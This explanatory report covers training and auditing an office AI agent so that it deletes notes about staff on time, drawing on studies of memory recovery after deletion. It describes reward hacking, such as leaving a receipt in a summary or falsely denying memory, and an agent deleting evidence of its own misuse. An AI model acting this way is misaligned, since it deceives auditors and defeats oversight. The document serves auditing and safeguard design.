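Rewriting the summary sometimes loses a hotel rate, which slightly lowers the agent's reward. When the trainers check only the main store, the agent gets the most reward by deleting the note and leaving the receipt in the summary. It can learn to do this without intending to deceive anyone.

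One of the algorithms in *Memory-R1* makes the effect easy to calculate. It samples several actions for the same situation and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. If the algorithm samples each of the four actions once, leaving the receipt in the summary has an advantage of about +1.0 when the trainers check only the main store, and about −0.8 when they check every store. Training therefore reinforces the same behaviour in the first case and discourages it in the second.

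The trainers also have to define "recoverable". If they only ask the agent whether it remembers the receipt, an agent that falsely says no gets the same reward as one that has deleted the receipt. They should also search the agent's memory stores directly.

Too large a penalty can teach the agent to delete useful information. Suppose the agent fails to remove the receipt from the summary in one attempt out of five. If the penalty for each recoverable item is 10 points instead of 2, rewriting scores an average of 0.85 − 2 − 0.05, or −1.20, while deleting everything scores −0.40, so the agent would learn to delete everything, including the hotel rates.

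The agent may learn only to pass the checks its trainers use, so the company should keep some questions and stores out of training and use them only for audits.

### The same observation in two settings

Paired training cases can teach the agent that the rule allows it to note taxi receipts during expense checks, so that it doesn't learn to treat them as always forbidden. Both cases in a pair contain the same duplicate receipt, but the agent is checking expenses in one and drawing up a budget in the other. It should write a note in the first case and nothing in the second.

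Other pairs could vary the date or the organisation. The agent should keep a note in its eleventh month and delete it in its thirteenth. An agent that handles low-level concerns at a school should record that a teacher gave a pupil a lift home, while one that plans the school's timetable should not.

Trainers should count a pair as correct only if the agent gets both cases right. An agent that stores everything or stores nothing gets half of the cases right but none of the pairs. An agent that guesses gets a quarter of the pairs right.

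The two cases must not differ in any way that gives the answer away. If every forbidden case contained the word "private", the agent could learn the word and ignore the purpose. Zhang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they built the *ConMem* test cases. They barred the model that wrote their dialogues from mentioning the right decision, used another model to look for clues, and had two researchers review the results. Trainers could also swap the employees' names between the two cases, so that the agent can't learn to watch particular people.

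The same content can be worth storing for one person and not for another, as In and colleagues showed with users who had opposite habits. They tested whether content was useful to store, not whether the agent was allowed to store it. Training an agent on pairs that differ in whether it is allowed to keep an observation is still a proposal, and it is an open question whether a few hundred pairs would be enough.

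### Planting observations and looking for them later

To audit the rule, the company can plant observations that it knows to be false and see whether they disappear on time. An audit of the office agent could run as follows:

1. The auditor invents employees, gives them staff numbers that nobody holds, and puts duplicate receipts with distinctive numbers in their expense files.
2. The auditor creates matching employees whose receipts are all in order. These controls show how often the agent would name a duplicate by guessing.
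3. The agent carries out its ordinary work on both groups.
4. Before the notes expire, the auditor checks that the planned searches can find them.
5. After the expiry date, the auditor searches the notes, summaries, search index, older versions and logs, and questions the agent in new sessions.

An auditor can't rely on the visible list of memories, because the *FORGETMENOT* audit found that commercial products could recall much that their lists left out. To avoid waiting a year, the auditor can run a copy of the system with its clock set forward. The copy may lack the live system's backups, so the auditor should also plant some notes in the live system and track them for twelve months.

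In June 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested most of the stages of such an audit in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*. They planted random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in users' past conversations, stored the conversations as full text, key facts or one-sentence summaries, and then deleted the codes in various ways. Finally, they asked the agent for the codes directly, asked what it remembered about the user, and tried to trick it into printing its memory.

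Their Forgetting Residue Score is the share of codes that an agent still reproduces after deletion. They calculated it separately for the original text and the summaries and reported the worse of the two. The results for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, were:

| Deletion | Full text stored | Key facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 21% |
| Original text only | 0% | 21% |
| Original text and derived copies | 0% | 0% |

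Deleting only the original made no difference when the agent worked from extracted facts. With GPT-4o-mini, 22% of the codes remained recoverable in the same situation. But recovery fell to zero for both models whenever the researchers also treated the derived copies, whether by rewriting the summaries from cleaned text, removing the code from every store, or replacing it with a redaction marker.

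The results are clear, but the test was small. Chen and colleagues ran the deletion part on only 50 conversation histories, searched for exact copies of the codes, and did not examine search indexes or caches separately. Their summaries also tended to drop random codes but keep ordinary facts. A note that an employee claimed a taxi fare twice might therefore survive more often than the codes did, reworded so that an exact search would miss it.

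*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) added a control group. For each invented secret, one agent saw it and then had the original record deleted, while an otherwise identical agent never saw it. A single question recovered the secret from the exposed agent in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of secret. None of the unexposed agents produced the secret. The rates are higher than in Chen and colleagues' study, probably because the summaries in *AfterDeleteBench* copied the original text word for word.

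Recovery fell to zero when the system recorded which entries each summary came from and rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted entry. Saleh and colleagues had complete records of these sources, but many real systems don't, which is another reason to attach the receipt number to every note and summary.

The study's official recovery score was zero for two of the three models because the scoring program looked for the answer in the wrong field. About three quarters of the models' raw replies contained the secret, so an auditor should save the full replies. To avoid another auditing error, the scoring rules in *HEAMS* (2026), a test of agent memory, fail any answer that reveals deleted information, even if the agent adds that it has been deleted.

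An auditor's questions can restore a memory. When one model in *AfterDeleteBench* was allowed to save the secret it had just revealed, it reproduced the secret in all 76 later sessions, compared with 64 without saving. Saving had no consistent effect on the other two models. An auditor who asks the live agent whether anyone claimed a taxi fare twice may leave that question in a transcript. It is safer to question a copy of the agent and then destroy the copy.

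An agent's silence is weaker evidence than it seems. For *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets that a reader could also work out from ordinary messages. In one, a company hired a firm that belonged to its finance chief's wife, which a reader could work out by combining a contract, a company filing and a few other records. The researchers deleted the message that stated each secret, along with everything derived from it. They then had a language model choose ten more messages to delete.

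In the simplest memory system, agents using their own search then answered 8% to 11% of questions about the secrets. When the researchers gave the same models the surviving evidence, they recovered 41% to 46%. An audit that only questioned the agent would have missed most of the remaining risk. Some systems keep the full record on purpose. Lin and colleagues describe one, Reglos, that responds to a request to forget a fact by adding a marker and telling the model not to use the fact.

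For the taxi receipt, the expense files remain as evidence after every note is gone. The audit should therefore report both whether the agent's own notes have disappeared and whether an agent without access to the expense files can still work out what they contained.

### How many planted notes are enough

If the system fails to delete a share p of its notes, and the failures are independent, then the chance that none of n planted notes survives is

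(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance that none of 300 planted notes survive is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A failure rate of 1% or more is therefore unlikely if the auditor finds no survivors. If none of n notes survive, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so establishing a rate below 0.1% would take 3,000 notes with no survivors. If one of the 300 survives, the upper limit rises from about 1% to about 1.6%.

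By the same arithmetic, when Chen and colleagues find no residue in 50 histories, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%.

Planted notes are rarely independent. Suppose the auditor plants ten notes in each of 30 sessions and the agent writes one summary per session. A single faulty summary could then preserve several notes. If the correlation within a session is 0.5, the formula for overlapping observations makes the 300 notes equivalent to only about 55 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 5%. Planting one note in each of 300 sessions avoids this.

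The searches may also miss notes that remain after their expiry date. If they find only half of the notes known to be in the system before that date, then finding none afterwards supports an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate, instead of 1%. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high for some uses, since an agent that writes 5,000 notes a year would fail to delete 50 of them.

### Proving deletion without keeping the observation

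The company may have to prove that it deleted a note. A log entry such as "deleted suspicion that this employee claimed a taxi fare twice" would preserve the suspicion, but without any entry, nobody can tell a deleted note from one that never existed.

Auditors could check deletions using a log that leaves out the content of the notes. Each entry could hold a random record number, the number of the retention rule, the dates of creation and deletion, and the stores that the deletion program checked. It would omit the employee's name, the receipt number and the agent's words. Even where the EU's AI Act requires logs, they need not repeat the text of a note.

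Employees could use such a log if the company gave them the record number when it told them about the note. They could then check that the company had deleted that record on time, while anyone else would see only a number. The dates may still reveal something in a small department, so the company could publish daily totals and let only the auditor see individual entries.

The system may also need to recognise a deleted note if the agent tries to write it again. *AfterDeleteBench* tested a method in which the system uses a secret key to calculate a fingerprint of the exact information at deletion, and stores only the fingerprint. The system later calculates a fingerprint for each proposed note with the same key and blocks any match.

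The filter blocked every attempt to write the same secret back. But it did not remove anything already in a summary, and it matched only exact copies, so changing one letter would defeat it. Anyone who holds the filter's key can test guesses about particular employees, as with the key to Callisto's labels, so the company should destroy the key when it no longer needs to block the note.

Cryptography can make the log harder to falsify. If each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, nobody can remove an entry from the middle undetected. Other methods can prove that a program carried out an agreed deletion procedure. Lin and colleagues, discussing information in a model's weights, point out that such proofs don't establish that the model has forgotten anything. For the office agent, a valid proof that a program deleted the note would give no evidence about whether the note's content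 survives in a summary the program never opened, so the company needs planted notes as well as a log.

### Who may delete

An agent that is allowed to delete observations about staff can also delete evidence of its own conduct. Suppose the agent improperly uses the taxi receipt in October to advise against a company credit card, then deletes the note. The manager would see only the advice. The agent could do this without scheming, because a reward that penalises forbidden notes gives it a reason to delete them whether or not it has already misused them.

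The researcher Chad DeChant has proposed principles for agents that remember past events. People should be able to interpret the memories, either directly or through reliable summaries. Users, but not agents, should be able to add and delete them. The memories should be separate from the model's weights so that they can be removed cleanly. DeChant accepts that it may be hard to let users edit memories easily while preventing agents from editing them.

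This conflicts with *Memory-R1*, which trains an agent to update and delete its own entries. The two approaches can partly coexist if the agent only proposes changes and separate software applies only those the rule allows. The agent would still learn which notes to propose for deletion.

If users had full control, they too could hide misconduct. The sales manager should not be able to erase a record that the office agent misused the receipt on the manager's behalf. In the earlier example from an AI company, the user who asked for misleading audit material would have had a strong reason to delete those conversations. A proposal by In and colleagues would let users approve each memory before the system stores it. In an office, someone would then have to read every suspicion about every colleague.

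The company could divide the powers instead:

| Action | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Write a note about a duplicate | The agent, through the filter |
| Mark a receipt as explained | A finance reviewer |
| Delete a note when it expires | A program that the agent can't change |
| Delete a note early | The data protection officer, including at the employee's request |
| Pause deletion for a lawsuit | The company's lawyers |
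| Plant test notes and read the deletion log | An auditor outside finance |

The log of the agent's actions should be separate from the notes and the deletion log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. It could show that the agent loaded record 8841 during a credit-card request, without repeating the record's contents. After the note is deleted, the auditor could still see that the agent had opened an expense note during a task other than an expense check.

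A record number may not be enough to explain why the agent gave its advice. For early deletions, the company could hide the note from the agent at once but keep a sealed copy for 30 days, which the auditor could open if the action log shows improper use. Those 30 days should fall within the twelve months the company has announced to staff, so that the safeguard doesn't become a way to keep notes for longer.

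This division of powers is a proposal, but the company could test it. The auditor could give a copy of the agent an invented employee's receipt, prompt it to use the receipt in a credit-card decision, and then ask it to remove all traces. The test would succeed if the agent's tools blocked the deletion, or if the auditor could still tell from the logs which task had opened the note.
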